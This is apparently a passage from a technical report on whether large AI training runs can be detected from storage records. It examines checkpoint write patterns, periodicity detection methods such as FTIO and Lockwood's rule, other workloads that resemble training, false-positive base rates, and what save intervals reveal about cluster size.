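The number of servers writing at once also depends on the software. OpenSora, a program for training video models, avoids duplicates by letting only one data-parallel replica write. In Hao and colleagues' example with two replicas, half of the servers write nothing, and the save takes twice as long as it would if both replicas shared the work. An observer who counted the servers that write would underestimate the cluster's size by half.

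### What Huawei and ByteDance can observe

AI jobs now use more than 10% of the storage bandwidth in one of Huawei's data centres, and Hao and colleagues identify periodic checkpoint writes as the most demanding storage traffic in training. AITurbo gives Huawei more information than an ordinary storage service would. To use its grouped writes, a customer's software must declare which processes are writing together. During the first save, the accelerators also send a controller the names of their files or tensors, along with checksums (short codes computed from the data) that let it recognise duplicates. A provider running this service therefore doesn't have to infer from timing alone which servers belong to the same job.

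AITurbo also relies on the similarity between a run's saves, working out how to distribute the data once and reusing the plan for later saves. Hao and colleagues had to make an exception for the first few training steps, when much of the optimizer state is still zero and the controller can therefore wrongly identify different pieces as copies of each other. These zeros could also make a run's earliest checkpoints smaller than the rest on a storage system that removes duplicates by content.

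ByteDance has the most detailed published records. For each operation, its storage software logs the file path, operation type, request size, start and end times, and delay. HDFS normally keeps three copies of every file, so writes measured at the drives total about three times the volume that the training servers sent. An observer who mistook that total for the checkpoint's size would estimate a model about three times too large.

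Reading checkpoints also leaves a trace. ByteDance typically tests a checkpoint every thousand training steps, or one checkpoint in five for a run that saves every 200 steps. For a large multimodal model, collecting the necessary parts of one checkpoint meant reading about 2.6 terabytes from another data centre. Over 30 days, the company ran 3,589 such tests for 19 training tasks. Restarts cause an even sharper burst of reads, because every server must load its share of the checkpoint before training can continue. Thousands of processes then request the same few files at once, including the metadata and the parts of the model that all of them use.

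Chen and colleagues could tell these activities apart with confidence because they matched the storage logs to timings from the training software. An outside observer would have to recognise saves, tests and restarts from the storage records alone.

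## Finding training runs in storage records

An observer with only storage records can look for a training run's regular saves. On a quiet storage system, these are easy to see in a graph, but searching months of records from many clusters requires an automatic procedure. *Capturing Periodic I/O Using Frequency Techniques* (Tarraf, Bandet and colleagues, 2023) describes a general one called FTIO, which calculates how often a program writes to storage. (I/O, short for input/output, means reading and writing data.) Lockwood uses a simpler rule designed for AI clusters and has applied it to VAST's own records.

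### From write rate to frequency

FTIO comes from research on supercomputers, where many programs share one storage system and slow each other down when they write at the same time. A scheduler can use information about how often each program writes to keep their writes apart. FTIO finds this by treating the write rate as a signal and identifying its strongest frequency, so it doesn't need to mark where each burst of writes starts and ends. Because a storage system receives only a stream of separate requests, marking bursts would require choosing how long a pause must last to separate two of them, and the right length differs between systems and between programs.

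The program starts with the write rate at N evenly spaced moments, x₀ to x₍N−1₎, and computes the discrete Fourier transform:

X_k = Σ x_n · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1

Each k stands for a wave that completes exactly k cycles during the time covered by the record. The size of X_k shows how closely the write rate rises and falls with that wave. FTIO leaves out k = 0, which represents only the average rate, and converts the rest to power:

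p_k = |X_k|² / N

Squaring makes a strong wave stand out from the many weak ones that random variation produces.

Every signal has a strongest frequency, even pure noise, so FTIO also checks whether the strongest one is exceptional. It calculates a Z-score for each frequency, the number of standard deviations by which its power exceeds the average:

z_k = (p_k − average power) / standard deviation of the power

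A frequency becomes a candidate if its Z-score is at least 3 and at least 80% of the highest Z-score. If there is one candidate, FTIO reports it as the dominant frequency, and one divided by that frequency gives the period. If there are two, it reports the stronger. If there are none, or more than two, it classifies the signal as probably not periodic. However, if candidates are doublings of one another, FTIO ignores the higher ones, because regular short bursts also produce peaks at those higher frequencies.

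Tarraf and colleagues demonstrate this on IOR, a standard program for testing storage, which they ran with 9,216 processes and eight rounds of writing. They sampled the write rate ten times a second for about 782 seconds. One of nearly 4,000 frequencies stood out, with a period of 111.67 seconds and a confidence of 60.5%.

Eight bursts are too few to justify those two decimal places. The period is exactly one-seventh of the time covered, and the nearest periods the transform could have returned were one-sixth (130 seconds) and one-eighth (98 seconds). Longer records narrow these gaps. For a training run that saves every 40 minutes, a week of records would separate periods about ten seconds apart.

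The confidence figure is an average of two shares, not the probability that the writes are periodic. The first is the dominant frequency's share of the combined Z-scores of all frequencies that score 3 or more. The second is its share of the combined Z-scores of all frequencies that reach at least 80% of the highest score. When no other frequency scores that high, the second share is 100%, so the confidence can't fall below 50%. In the IOR example, the first share was 21% and the second was 100%, which gives a confidence of 60.5%.

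FTIO can check the result with autocorrelation, which compares the signal with a delayed copy of itself. The two match well when the delay equals the period or a multiple of it, so the distance between good matches gives a second estimate of the period. In the example, FTIO found 17 such distances, discarded 12 as outliers and averaged the other five to get 104.8 seconds. This check raised the confidence to 86.5%, the average of the confidence from the transform (62.5% after a small adjustment), the consistency of the five remaining distances (99.6%) and their agreement with the transform (97.6%). The consistency figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because FTIO calculated it after removing most of the distances that disagreed.

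### What the 11% error measures

Tarraf and colleagues report a mean error below 11%. They measured it on partly artificial records, because in a real program no one knows exactly when each burst begins. They recorded 99 real bursts from IOR, each about ten seconds long, and joined them into sequences of 20 with known gaps.

Lengthening the gaps or adding background writes had little effect, with all errors below 1%. When the processes within a burst started at different times, which stretches the burst and leaves holes in it, the mean error rose to as much as 11%, and errors reached 100% in extreme cases. Uneven gaps could cause even larger errors. The median error stayed below 5.5% when the standard deviation of the gaps was no more than half their average length. For more irregular gaps, the researchers report only that the median stayed below 33%, and 26 of the 3,400 sequences produced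 errors above 200%.

Checkpoint writes should be among the easier cases, since the servers start writing almost together and the software normally saves after a fixed number of steps. But the 11% is an error in the length of the period, measured on sequences that the researchers had built from repeated bursts, so it doesn't show how often FTIO would report a period in traffic that has none. FTIO's designers also didn't need great accuracy. When they deliberately changed its periods by 50% before passing them to a scheduler, the system's utilisation got only 4% worse. An inspector using a detected period as evidence would presumably need it to be more accurate.

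FTIO's data also came from a source that a storage operator doesn't have, a small library that Tarraf and colleagues attached to each program to record its writes. They point out that file-system monitoring could supply the data instead, and one of their examples shows that coarse data can be enough. The example is a day-long profile of Nek5000, a program that simulates turbulence, with about one value every three minutes. The result depended on which part of the profile they analyzed. FTIO found no period in the whole profile, because a few bursts were several times larger than the rest and some came at irregular times. When they kept only the first 56,000 seconds (about 15.5 hours), FTIO found a period of 77 minutes with 85% confidence.

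This could matter for training runs because they crash. A run might save every 15 minutes and fail every 150 minutes on average. After each restart, the saves resume at a new point in the cycle, so a long record consists of short regular stretches whose timing doesn't line up, and the dominant frequency blurs. FTIO can limit the problem by discarding old data. In one test, once it had found a dominant frequency three times, it kept only the last three periods.

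Very short bursts may also be hard to identify as periodic, because a brief burst repeated at long intervals produces a spectrum with many peaks of similar height. In VAST's 800-billion-parameter run, where drains took up 9% of the time, the peak at twice the basic frequency would have about 92% of the power of the main one if the bursts were flat and perfectly regular. FTIO ignores doublings, so it would still find the right period. In ByteDance's large text-only run, saves took up only 1.6% of the time. By the same calculation, about 15 peaks would be at least 80% as high as the highest, and the published rule, applied literally, would classify the writes as not periodic. Tarraf and colleagues saw slightly better results with longer gaps, so their software may handle this better than the written rule implies. Coarser sampling would also help by spreading out the bursts. But they tested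 FTIO on benchmarks and scientific simulations, not on AI training.

Well before FTIO, Liu, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2014) started from the storage side. In *Automatic Identification of Application I/O Signatures from Noisy Server-Side Traces*, they used the logs of total read and write rates that supercomputer operators already collect. They aimed to extract an individual application's signature from these noisy logs without interfering with the application. That is much closer to the position of a cloud provider or a storage vendor, who would also have to separate one customer's program from everything else on the system.

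### Lockwood's rule

Lockwood works with individual peaks instead of frequencies. The rule, which Lockwood presented at the ModSim meeting in August 2026, has three steps:

1. Find moments when the write rate peaks and the amount of stored data grows at the same time.
2. Group successive peaks into a series if their spacing is similar, within a factor of 1.5, and filter out noise.
3. Join series into a job if less than seven days separate them and their spacing is similar, within a factor of 2.

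Lockwood calls each series a "run" and each chain of series a "job", so a "job" is roughly what people usually call a training run.

Requiring stored data to grow excludes programs that write heavily but keep nothing, such as one that repeatedly overwrites the same temporary files. In the 800-billion-parameter run, each peak should have come with a jump of about 11 terabytes in used space. The requirement could also exclude some training, because a developer who keeps only the latest few checkpoints deletes an old one for every new one. If the deletion follows quickly, a record with infrequent measurements may show almost no growth.

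The factor of 1.5 allows for slow training steps and delayed drains. If peaks normally come 40 minutes apart, gaps of about 27 to 60 minutes would still fit the series. A single missed peak leaves an 80-minute gap and splits the series in two, but the procedure's last step would normally rejoin the halves. The seven-day allowance also joins the parts of a job interrupted by crashes and repairs.

Joining series this way can miscount jobs. If a team trained two unrelated models one after the other on the same cluster, with similar save intervals, the rule would count one job. If a team changed from saving every 15 minutes to every 40 partway through a job, the rule would count two. These mistakes hardly affect Lockwood's purpose, which is to work out how fast storage needs to be, but they would matter to a regulator who wanted to know how long a particular run lasted.

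Lockwood also kept only jobs where a single customer or user had the system to themselves. When two runs share storage, their peaks interleave and the spacing is no longer similar. For example, one run that saves every 30 minutes and another that saves every 40 can together produce gaps of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. FTIO handles this somewhat better because both frequencies remain in the signal, although it would report only the stronger one. FTIO's code is also public, whereas Lockwood's outline doesn't specify how high a peak must be or how the noise filter works, so another analyst could not reproduce the rule exactly.

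### Two surveys of VAST's records

Lockwood has published results from two surveys, which are easy to confuse. The abstract of Lockwood's 2026 talk still gives the checkpoint and run counts from the 2025 survey, while the slides report many more jobs.

| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Training found | 40 runs, with more than 85,000 checkpoints | 931 jobs |
| Clusters | 18 | 22, at four cloud providers |
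| Minimum size | runs on more than 1,024 GPUs | clusters with more than 1,024 GPUs |
| How checkpoints were grouped | statistical clustering | the three-step rule above |
| Estimated model size | 45 billion to over 1 trillion parameters | 36 billion to 1.3 trillion parameters |
| Overlap | median below 10% in almost every run | 10.8% for the median job |

The model sizes are Lockwood's estimates from the volume written.

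The 2025 survey found that checkpoints drained to shared storage at 50 to 200 gigabytes per second, with no clear relation to model size. *LLM training in practice* (Lockwood, 2025) concludes that a few hundred gigabytes per second are enough even for models with a trillion parameters. The write rate per GPU fell as models grew, because a larger run uses more GPUs but still saves only one replica. An observer therefore can't pick out the largest runs by their peak write rates. The total volume of each burst and the regularity of the bursts are better clues.

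The number of jobs is a poor guide to the number of large models that developers trained, so the rise from 40 runs to 931 jobs does not mean that training became 23 times as common. The 2026 survey covers slightly more clusters, and its minimum size applies to the cluster, so it can include jobs that used only some of the GPUs. It draws on 140,000 GPU-years of records (one GPU-year is one GPU observed for a year) and lists "183 wall-days of LLM training". If 183 days was the length of the survey, VAST was observing about 280,000 GPUs. If it was the combined length of all the jobs, the average job lasted less than five hours, and many of the 931 would have been short experiments or fragments of longer runs.

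### How the jobs behaved

The three-step rule depends on quiet stretches between peaks, so the overlap matters for detection. In the 2026 survey it varied widely:

| Share of jobs | Overlap at or below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 10.8% |
| 75% | 22.2% |
| 90% | 35.0% |
| 95% | 44.4% |

Only 39 jobs were writing checkpoints more than half the time, and the highest overlap was 86%. Most jobs therefore left long gaps between drains, which makes their peaks easy to separate. But the survey included only jobs that the rule had found. As the overlap approaches 100%, the peaks merge into a continuous flow, which the rule would probably miss. So jobs with high overlap may be rare in the survey partly because of how Lockwood searched for them.

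More than half of the jobs had an overlap above 10%, a level that was rare in the 2025 survey. Smaller jobs on slower storage or the new way of grouping peaks might explain the difference, but Lockwood does not compare the two results.

The records have to be detailed enough to show the gaps between bursts. The median save interval in the 2026 survey was 10 minutes, and developers seem to choose intervals more or less arbitrarily. At the median overlap, a 10-minute interval would mean a burst of about a minute, which would show clearly in records with one value per minute. Records with one value per hour would average six bursts together, and a training run would look like any other steady stream of writes.

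Reads provide a partial check on the rule. Lockwood lined up the records of 733 job restarts, rescaled them so that all the save intervals were the same length, and added them together. Writes recurred at every interval, but reads showed only one burst at the start, when the job loaded its checkpoint, and no regular bursts after that.

The regular writes in this combined picture prove little, because Lockwood selected the jobs for having them. The read burst is better evidence, because the selection rule doesn't use reads. It suggests that many of the detected jobs loaded a saved state and continued from it. Training runs do this after a failure, but so do long scientific simulations. The combined picture also can't show how many individual jobs followed the pattern.

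Lockwood also compared each job's peak write and read rates with the maximum its cluster's storage could deliver. In 86% of jobs, writes came closer to their limit than reads did. The typical job appears to have reached about 40% of the maximum write rate but only 6% of the maximum read rate. The two limits differ, and storage systems can often read faster than they write, so some of the 86% may still have read more gigabytes per second than they wrote. An observer using the balance of reads and writes as a sign of training would therefore need to know the storage system's limits as well as its traffic.

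### The missing error rates

Neither survey gives a false-positive rate (how often the method labels other jobs as training) or a miss rate (how often it fails to detect real training). Lockwood did not set out to measure either rate. Measuring them would require a list of jobs already known to be training or not, which storage records alone can't supply.

The surveys were also limited to places where the method was likely to succeed. They covered only known training clusters, left out the smallest ones, and missed any run that kept its checkpoints on node-local storage. Lockwood, the sole author, works for VAST. That is no reason to think the figures are wrong, but neither publication includes independent confirmation of them.

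The restriction to training clusters matters most, because the reliability of a detection depends on how common training is among the jobs examined. Suppose a rule finds 95% of training jobs and wrongly flags 5% of all other jobs. If nine jobs in ten are training, more than 99% of its detections would be correct. If only one in a hundred is, about 16% would be correct, and an inspector would investigate about five innocent users for every real case. These error rates are invented. The real ones could be much better or worse, and we can't estimate them from the 931 jobs.

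*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises the same problem for power monitoring, arguing that regulators can't base decisions on it until someone establishes its error bounds.

### What a proper test would measure

A test would need storage records from clusters that run many kinds of work, and a reliable list of what each job was. Supercomputing centres are a natural place to look, since their schedulers log who ran each job, on which servers and when. Cloud providers could compile a similar list with their customers' consent. Chen and colleagues have already matched ByteDance's storage logs to timings from its training software, so the matching is feasible.

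*Discovery of Application Workloads from Network File Traces* (2010) is a small precedent. It presents a method for recognising a program from the file requests it sends over a network, and tests it on common programs, such as compilers, and on standard benchmarks. The researchers knew which program had produced each record, so they could check the method's results. Lockwood's rule uses only total volumes and times, so good results from detailed request records would not necessarily carry over to it.

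The analysts should fix the rule, including the factor of 1.5, the seven-day allowance and the minimum peak height, before they see the answers. If they adjust these settings on some clusters, they should measure the errors on others. Otherwise the rule may fit only the habits of a few customers. Records from another vendor's storage would help show whether the method works outside VAST's systems.

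The miss rate should be broken down by job size, save interval and overlap. The rule might find nearly all runs with short, isolated bursts and almost none with continuous drains, and an overall figure would hide that difference. Jobs that never write to shared storage should count as misses if the purpose is to find all training on a cluster, but not if it is only to test how well the rule works on the records. A report should give the miss rate both ways.

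It would also help to know how quickly the rule detects a run. A run that saves every 10 minutes produces six peaks in 50 minutes, while one that saves every 40 minutes takes more than three hours. An overseer might accept a day's delay for a run that lasts two months, but a run made up of many short jobs could be over before anyone noticed it. The test should also record how often the rule splits one training run into several jobs or merges several runs into one, since this affects estimates of a run's length.

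The number of non-training jobs tested limits how low a false-positive rate the test can establish. If the rule flags none of n independent non-training jobs, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would therefore take about 300 non-training jobs with no false alarms. The sample needs many jobs that, like training, write large amounts of data at regular intervals, such as climate simulations and scheduled backups. A sample of web servers would prove very little, because they are easy to distinguish from training.

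## Other workloads that write in large periodic bursts

Programs other than AI training also write large amounts of data at regular intervals. This limits how well an observer can recognise a training run by its storage signature, the pattern it leaves in storage records.

Records from the pretraining of Upstage's 102-billion-parameter model provide a standard for comparison. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Lablup found that each server wrote about 20 gigabytes per save throughout the period examined, even though the cluster's peak write rate fell from about 43 to 31 gigabytes per second. Reads surged to about 230 gigabytes per second when a session started and the servers loaded the checkpoint and training data. The accumulating checkpoint files accounted for most of the growth in stored data. An observer could therefore look for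 bursts that stay the same size over weeks, many servers writing at once, heavy reads only at a restart, and growth in used space.

### Scientific simulations

Like a training run, a simulation of a plasma or a galaxy holds a large state in the memory of many servers, advances it step by step, and saves it so that a failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. *Periodic I/O scheduling for super-computers* (2017) gives figures for the four programs that wrote the most data on the American supercomputer Intrepid in 2011. The figures are for each program's most write-intensive pattern. The last column shows the language model whose checkpoint would be the same size, at 14 bytes per parameter.

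| Simulation | Computing time between writes | Data per write | Equivalent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulence 1 | 70 seconds | 128 GB | 9 billion parameters |
| Turbulence 2 | 1.2 seconds | 236 GB | 17 billion |
| Astrophysics | 4 minutes | 423 GB | 30 billion |
| Plasma physics | 2.1 hours | 34.3 TB | 2.5 trillion |

Turbulence 2 would be easy to rule out as a training run, because a program that writes 236 gigabytes after every 1.2 seconds of computing spends most of its time writing. The plasma simulation would be much harder to rule out. Each of its bursts was about three times as large as a checkpoint of the 800-billion-parameter model in VAST's records, and a training team could plausibly save every two hours.

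Burst size distinguishes some simulations from training but not others. The turbulence program Nek5000, which Tarraf and colleagues used to test FTIO, mostly wrote 7 gigabytes at a time, but it also wrote about 30 gigabytes twice and 75 gigabytes once. A pretraining run with a fixed model would not normally vary this much. Simulations that refine their grid as they run would also write varying amounts. But a simulation with a fixed grid and a fixed set of variables has a state of constant size, like a model with a fixed number of parameters.

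The other features are even less useful for telling training apart from a simulation. A simulation's servers also write at the same time, it also reads its saved state back after a failure, and its files also accumulate if the scientists keep them.

File counts might help an operator who records them tell training from simulation. Gossman and colleagues note that language-model checkpoints are similar in volume to those of traditional supercomputer programs but contain many more files. Simulations tend to save large continuous blocks or merge small pieces into one file per process, while training software can produce hundreds of files per process. The difference will shrink if developers combine small writes to speed up saving.

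Most supercomputer jobs write too little to be mistaken for AI training. On Blue Waters, another American supercomputer, 90% of the jobs that used the file system spent less than 0.04% of their running time reading or writing files, according to *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (2017). In Lockwood's 2026 survey, 95% of training jobs were draining checkpoints more than 1.4% of the time. The two measures are not identical, but the gap is wide. Still, the remaining tenth of jobs on a busy supercomputer could easily outnumber its large training runs.

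### Backups and data preparation

Backups of databases and virtual machines usually run at set times. A company might make a full copy every night or every week and save only the changes in between. Training runs save after a set number of steps, so their saves drift relative to the time of day. A burst at exactly 2 a.m. every day therefore suggests a backup, especially since the median job in Lockwood's survey saved every 10 minutes. Some databases back up their logs about that often, but the size of those backups varies with the number of transactions.

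Backups can resemble checkpoints both in having a steady size and in coming from many machines at once. A full backup of a database that hardly changes would be nearly the same size each time, and a company that backs up thousands of virtual machines at midnight has many machines writing simultaneously. Capacity growth doesn't distinguish backups from training either, because backup administrators and training teams both keep some copies and delete older ones. Reads are more useful for telling them apart if the original data is on the same storage system, because the backup software has to read that data while writing the copy. These comparisons are based on how backup software usually works, not on measured traces.

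Data preparation looks different from checkpointing. It includes copying raw data into place, converting text into tokens and dividing the result into files. *Benchmarking Storage Systems for Machine Learning Workloads Using NIO Bench* (2026) found that this work, at the beginning of a run, produced the highest rate of file operations, and that the training that followed wrote only periodic checkpoints. An observer would see a busy stretch of mixed reads and writes that ends when the dataset is ready. If regular bursts then begin, the earlier activity is weak evidence that they come from training. This evidence would be missing if the developer prepared the data on another system.

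Some operators put the two kinds of traffic on different hardware. The engineers who trained the open language model Apertus on the Swiss supercomputer Alps found that loading data and handling tokenized text involved many small reads, while checkpoints were large continuous writes. They moved the datasets to solid-state drives and sent the checkpoints to hard disks (*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, 2026). An operator with this arrangement could look for checkpoints in the hard disks' records alone.

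### Fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning trains every parameter of an existing model, so its checkpoints are as large as those from pretraining with the same recipe. Its servers also write at the same time, and its files accumulate in the same way. The most useful difference is that fine-tuning usually takes hours or days rather than months.

Duration is not a reliable guide, though. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two months of work on an existing model with 106 billion parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and several side experiments, on a cluster of 512 NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The paper reports keeping "multi-terabyte checkpoints" on shared storage. A checkpoint of this model would take about 1.1 terabytes at 10 bytes per parameter with Muon, the optimizer used, or 1.5 terabytes at the usual 14 bytes, so the phrase may be loose or may refer to several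 checkpoints together. Either way, the bursts could pass for those of a medium-sized pretraining run.

The first read may also help distinguish fine-tuning from pretraining. Pretraining starts from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts by reading the weights of an existing model. At 2 bytes per parameter, this read would be one-seventh as large as each later checkpoint. A pretraining run that resumes after a failure also has to read the optimizer state. But these ratios apply to a single copy of the model. If eight data-parallel replicas each load their own copy, they read 16 bytes per parameter in total, slightly more than a full checkpoint. To tell these cases apart, the observer would need to know the number of replicas or have records of individual files.

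Fine-tuning with an adapter produces tiny checkpoints, so an observer is unlikely to mistake it for a large pretraining run but can miss work on a very large model.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement-learning post-training, a pretrained model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. Usually one group of GPUs trains the model while another, the inference servers, generates the attempts. The inference servers need new weights every time the model changes, perhaps after every training step, so the run moves weights far more often than it needs to save checkpoints.

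Much of this traffic never reaches shared storage. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) compares about ten systems for moving the weights and concentrates on transfers over the network between GPUs. These transfers are large enough that GPUs in one production workload spent up to 27% of the time waiting for them. When a run uses such a system, the storage operator sees only its full checkpoints, which can look just like those from pretraining.

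Other systems do use storage. *AcceRL* (2026) reports that in systems such as AReaL, the trainer saves the weights to a shared disk after a training step and the inference servers load them from there. A burst of reads then follows each write, whereas pretraining reads heavily at restarts. This difference helps tell the two workloads apart but is not decisive, because developers such as ByteDance also read checkpoints during pretraining to test them.

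Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured a run that exchanged everything through cloud object storage. It trained 7-billion-parameter models on a platform called grail, where the trainer and the inference machines synchronize about every six minutes. A full copy of the weights would have been 14 gigabytes, but the trainer uploaded only the weights that had changed, and the average upload was 108 megabytes. The uploads were this small because reinforcement learning changes the weights so little that about 99% of them stay the same after each step once they are rounded to 16 bits.

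An observer who mistook these uploads for full checkpoints would badly underestimate the model's size. At 14 bytes per parameter, a 14-gigabyte upload would suggest a model with one billion parameters, and a 108-megabyte upload one with about 8 million. The direction of the traffic would be a better clue than its size. The inference machines on grail upload their answers to the same storage, and the trainer downloads them, so data moves both ways in every six-minute window.

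The interval between saves may also be less regular than in pretraining. Jiang and colleagues note that tasks such as software engineering take a long and highly variable time, and Senghaas and colleagues point out that answers grow longer as reinforcement learning proceeds. If a run saves after a fixed number of steps, its interval could therefore fluctuate and gradually lengthen.

*NIO Bench* concludes that reinforcement learning produces negligible storage traffic because it generates its training data in memory. The large INTELLECT-3 run was an exception, since its team kept both checkpoints and records of the model's attempts on shared storage.

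### Inference

Running a finished model mostly involves reading from storage. Its servers load the weights when they start, and operators add servers when demand rises. In an example Hao and colleagues calculated from a record of real requests, a service had to grow from one copy of the model to three about 200 seconds into the record. The new copies would all read the same weights at once. An observer would see groups of servers suddenly start reading, as after a training restart, but no regular large writes afterwards.

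Inference servers can also write large amounts of data if they store the KV cache, the intermediate numbers a language model computes for each token of a text. A server that keeps these numbers can reuse them when another request begins with the same text. *HBF Sucks?* (2026) mentions that the Chinese developer DeepSeek keeps such a cache on disk for its public service. In production records, most reuse happens within minutes, but some happens only after tens of minutes.

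He, Shi and colleagues (2026) recorded the drive traffic from this caching in *Characterizing Predictability—Throughput Trade-offs of KV-Cache SSD Offloading in LMCache for LLM Serving*. They sent sets of 100 short requests to a single-GPU workstation running LMCache, a widely used caching program. When the requests varied, the newer of the two LMCache versions they studied wrote 20 to 48 megabytes per request, or roughly 0.12 megabytes per token. When all the requests were identical, it wrote about 12 megabytes once and read that data back 99 times.

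At 48 megabytes per request, a service would need about 230,000 requests to write as much as one 11.2-terabyte checkpoint. Large services handle more requests than that, and longer prompts would increase the volume of each one. But the writes should rise and fall with user demand instead of arriving in equal bursts every 10 minutes. Used space should also stop growing when the cache is full. The older version of LMCache did produce spikes, because the operating system collected writes in memory and released them later, but they were irregular. He and colleagues used a drive inside the workstation, and an operator of shared storage would not see writes to such a drive.

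### How a rare target changes the result

Even a rule that rejects nearly all these other workloads can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a cloud provider searches one month of records for large pretraining runs. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Workload | Jobs | Share flagged | Jobs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pretraining runs | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Simulations | 500 | 10% | 50 |
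| Full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Backups | 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 |
| Inference and everything else | 14,090 | 0.1% | 14 |

The rule wrongly flags 114 of the 19,990 other jobs, a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. Yet only 9 of its 123 detections are large pretraining runs, or about one in 14. The general relation is:

odds after detection = odds before × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

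Here a detection multiplies the odds by about 158, but they started at only about 1 to 2,000.

The provider could improve the result by flagging only jobs that keep writing bursts of at least a terabyte for at least two weeks. Suppose this keeps all nine pretraining runs and removes every backup, every inference job and four-fifths of the flagged simulations and post-training jobs. That would leave 10 simulations and 8 post-training jobs, so only a third of the remaining detections would be correct.

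Checking the same records for longer would not necessarily help, because the remaining errors are systematic. A long simulation with a state of constant size would keep passing the test, and so would months of full fine-tuning or of reinforcement learning with weight transfers over the GPU network. Storage records alone also can't distinguish pretraining from continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model on a large amount of new text. Both can have the same state size, save interval and restarts, and the only difference may be an initial read of the old weights, months before the observer started looking.

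## What the time between saves reveals

An observer who has found a run in storage records can easily measure its save interval. A formula from the 1970s gives the best interval based on how often the hardware fails. Larger clusters fail more often, so the interval would help reveal the number of GPUs if developers followed the formula, but most don't appear to. An observer can learn more from changes in the interval and from breaks caused by restarts.

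### The Young/Daly formula

A developer who saves often loses time to saving, and one who saves rarely loses more work at each failure. Let δ be the time that one save holds up training, T the save interval and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a share δ/T of the running time. A failure can come at any moment between two saves, so it destroys T/2 of work on average, once every M. The total share of time wasted is:

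waste = δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest where δ/T² = 1/(2M), which gives:

T = √(2δM)

John Young published this result in 1974 and John Daly refined it in 2006. Restart time adds to the waste but doesn't change the best interval, because a run restarts once per failure however often it saves. *Leto* (2026) still uses the formula to set save intervals when comparing recovery systems, and *GoCkpt* (2025) derives the same trade-off with the interval counted in training steps.

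If a run saves at k times the best interval, it wastes (k + 1/k)/2 times the minimum amount of time. A run that saves half as often as it should therefore wastes only 25% more time than the minimum. If that minimum is 1 or 2% of the running time, developers have little reason to choose the interval exactly.

To get from the interval to the size of the cluster, an observer needs to know how failures grow with the number of GPUs. According to *SPARe* (2026), Kokolis and colleagues found that the mean time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs for jobs with more than 32 of them. If m is the number of GPU-hours per failure and N the number of GPUs, then M = m/N, and the formula becomes:

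N = 2δm / T²

Because T is squared, a developer who saves half as often as the formula recommends appears to have a quarter of the GPUs it really has. The observer also has to guess m. Meta's training of Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. (Lockwood's figure for a model of the same size is 150 minutes.) Meta's rate works out to about 51,000 GPU-hours per failure.

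### Modelled intervals for very large clusters

MLCommons used the Llama 3 failures to model how often larger clusters would need to save. In *Take a Break* (2026), John Mazzie, an engineer at the memory manufacturer Micron, gives a stricter estimate for the largest clusters, aiming for 97.5% "goodput", the share of total time that goes into useful training.

| | MLCommons, 16,000 accelerators | MLCommons, 100,000 accelerators | Mazzie, 100,000 GPUs |
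|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | about 7.8 | about 48 | 50–60 |
| Saves per day | 155 | 967 | 2,000–2,500 |
| Save interval | 9.3 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 30–40 seconds |
| Saves per failure | 20 | 20 | about 40 |

The two estimates for 100,000 GPUs differ mainly because Mazzie tolerates half as much lost work. MLCommons starts from a rule of thumb that a failure should destroy at most 5% of the progress since the previous failure, which requires 20 saves per failure. Under this rule, doubling the number of GPUs halves the time between saves. Neither estimate comes from the Young/Daly formula, under which the same doubling shortens that time by only 29%.

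An observer's estimate of a run's size therefore depends heavily on the choice of rule. MLCommons calculates that saves on the smaller cluster can take up to 28 seconds. If they took that long on both clusters, Young/Daly would give a save interval of about 13 minutes for 16,000 accelerators and 5 minutes for 100,000. A run that saved every 5 minutes could then have about 100,000 accelerators under Young/Daly but fewer than 30,000 under the other rule.

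### A run that followed the formula

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives the Young/Daly formula from the same two sources of lost time. Its developers used the formula to set a save interval of 48 minutes, but they don't give the failure rate they assumed. They also cut the time per save from 269 seconds to 30 by reusing metadata.

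An observer trying to estimate the number of GPUs from the time between saves would need to know which save time the developers used. An interval of 48 minutes implies a failure every 38 hours if the save time is 30 seconds, but every 4.3 hours if it is 269 seconds. At Llama 3's failure rate, that would mean about 1,300 or 12,000 GPUs, respectively. The developers measured their training speed on 2,016 GPUs.

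Faster saving also seems to have shortened the interval between saves. Saving took 2.43% of total training time before the improvement and 0.82% afterwards, which implies that the interval fell from roughly three hours to roughly one. The formula predicts this change when saves become nine times faster. In storage records, the shorter interval could look like the result of a ninefold increase in cluster size.

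### What 931 jobs show

The 2026 survey of VAST's storage records provides the best test of whether developers generally follow such a rule. Lockwood calculated how much of the variation in save intervals across the 931 jobs each of several factors could account for:

| Factor | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Which cluster ran the job | 16% |
| Share of the cluster's maximum write bandwidth that the job used | 14% |
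| Irregularity of the interval | 14% |
| Model size | 8% |
| Cloud provider | 7% |
| Other write traffic on the system | 5% |
| Number of GPUs in the cluster | 2% |
| Unexplained | 63% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. For example, someone who knows which cluster ran a job usually also knows how many GPUs that cluster has. Lockwood suggests that the differences between clusters reflect their hardware, users and usage policies, and concludes that users seem to pick intervals arbitrarily.

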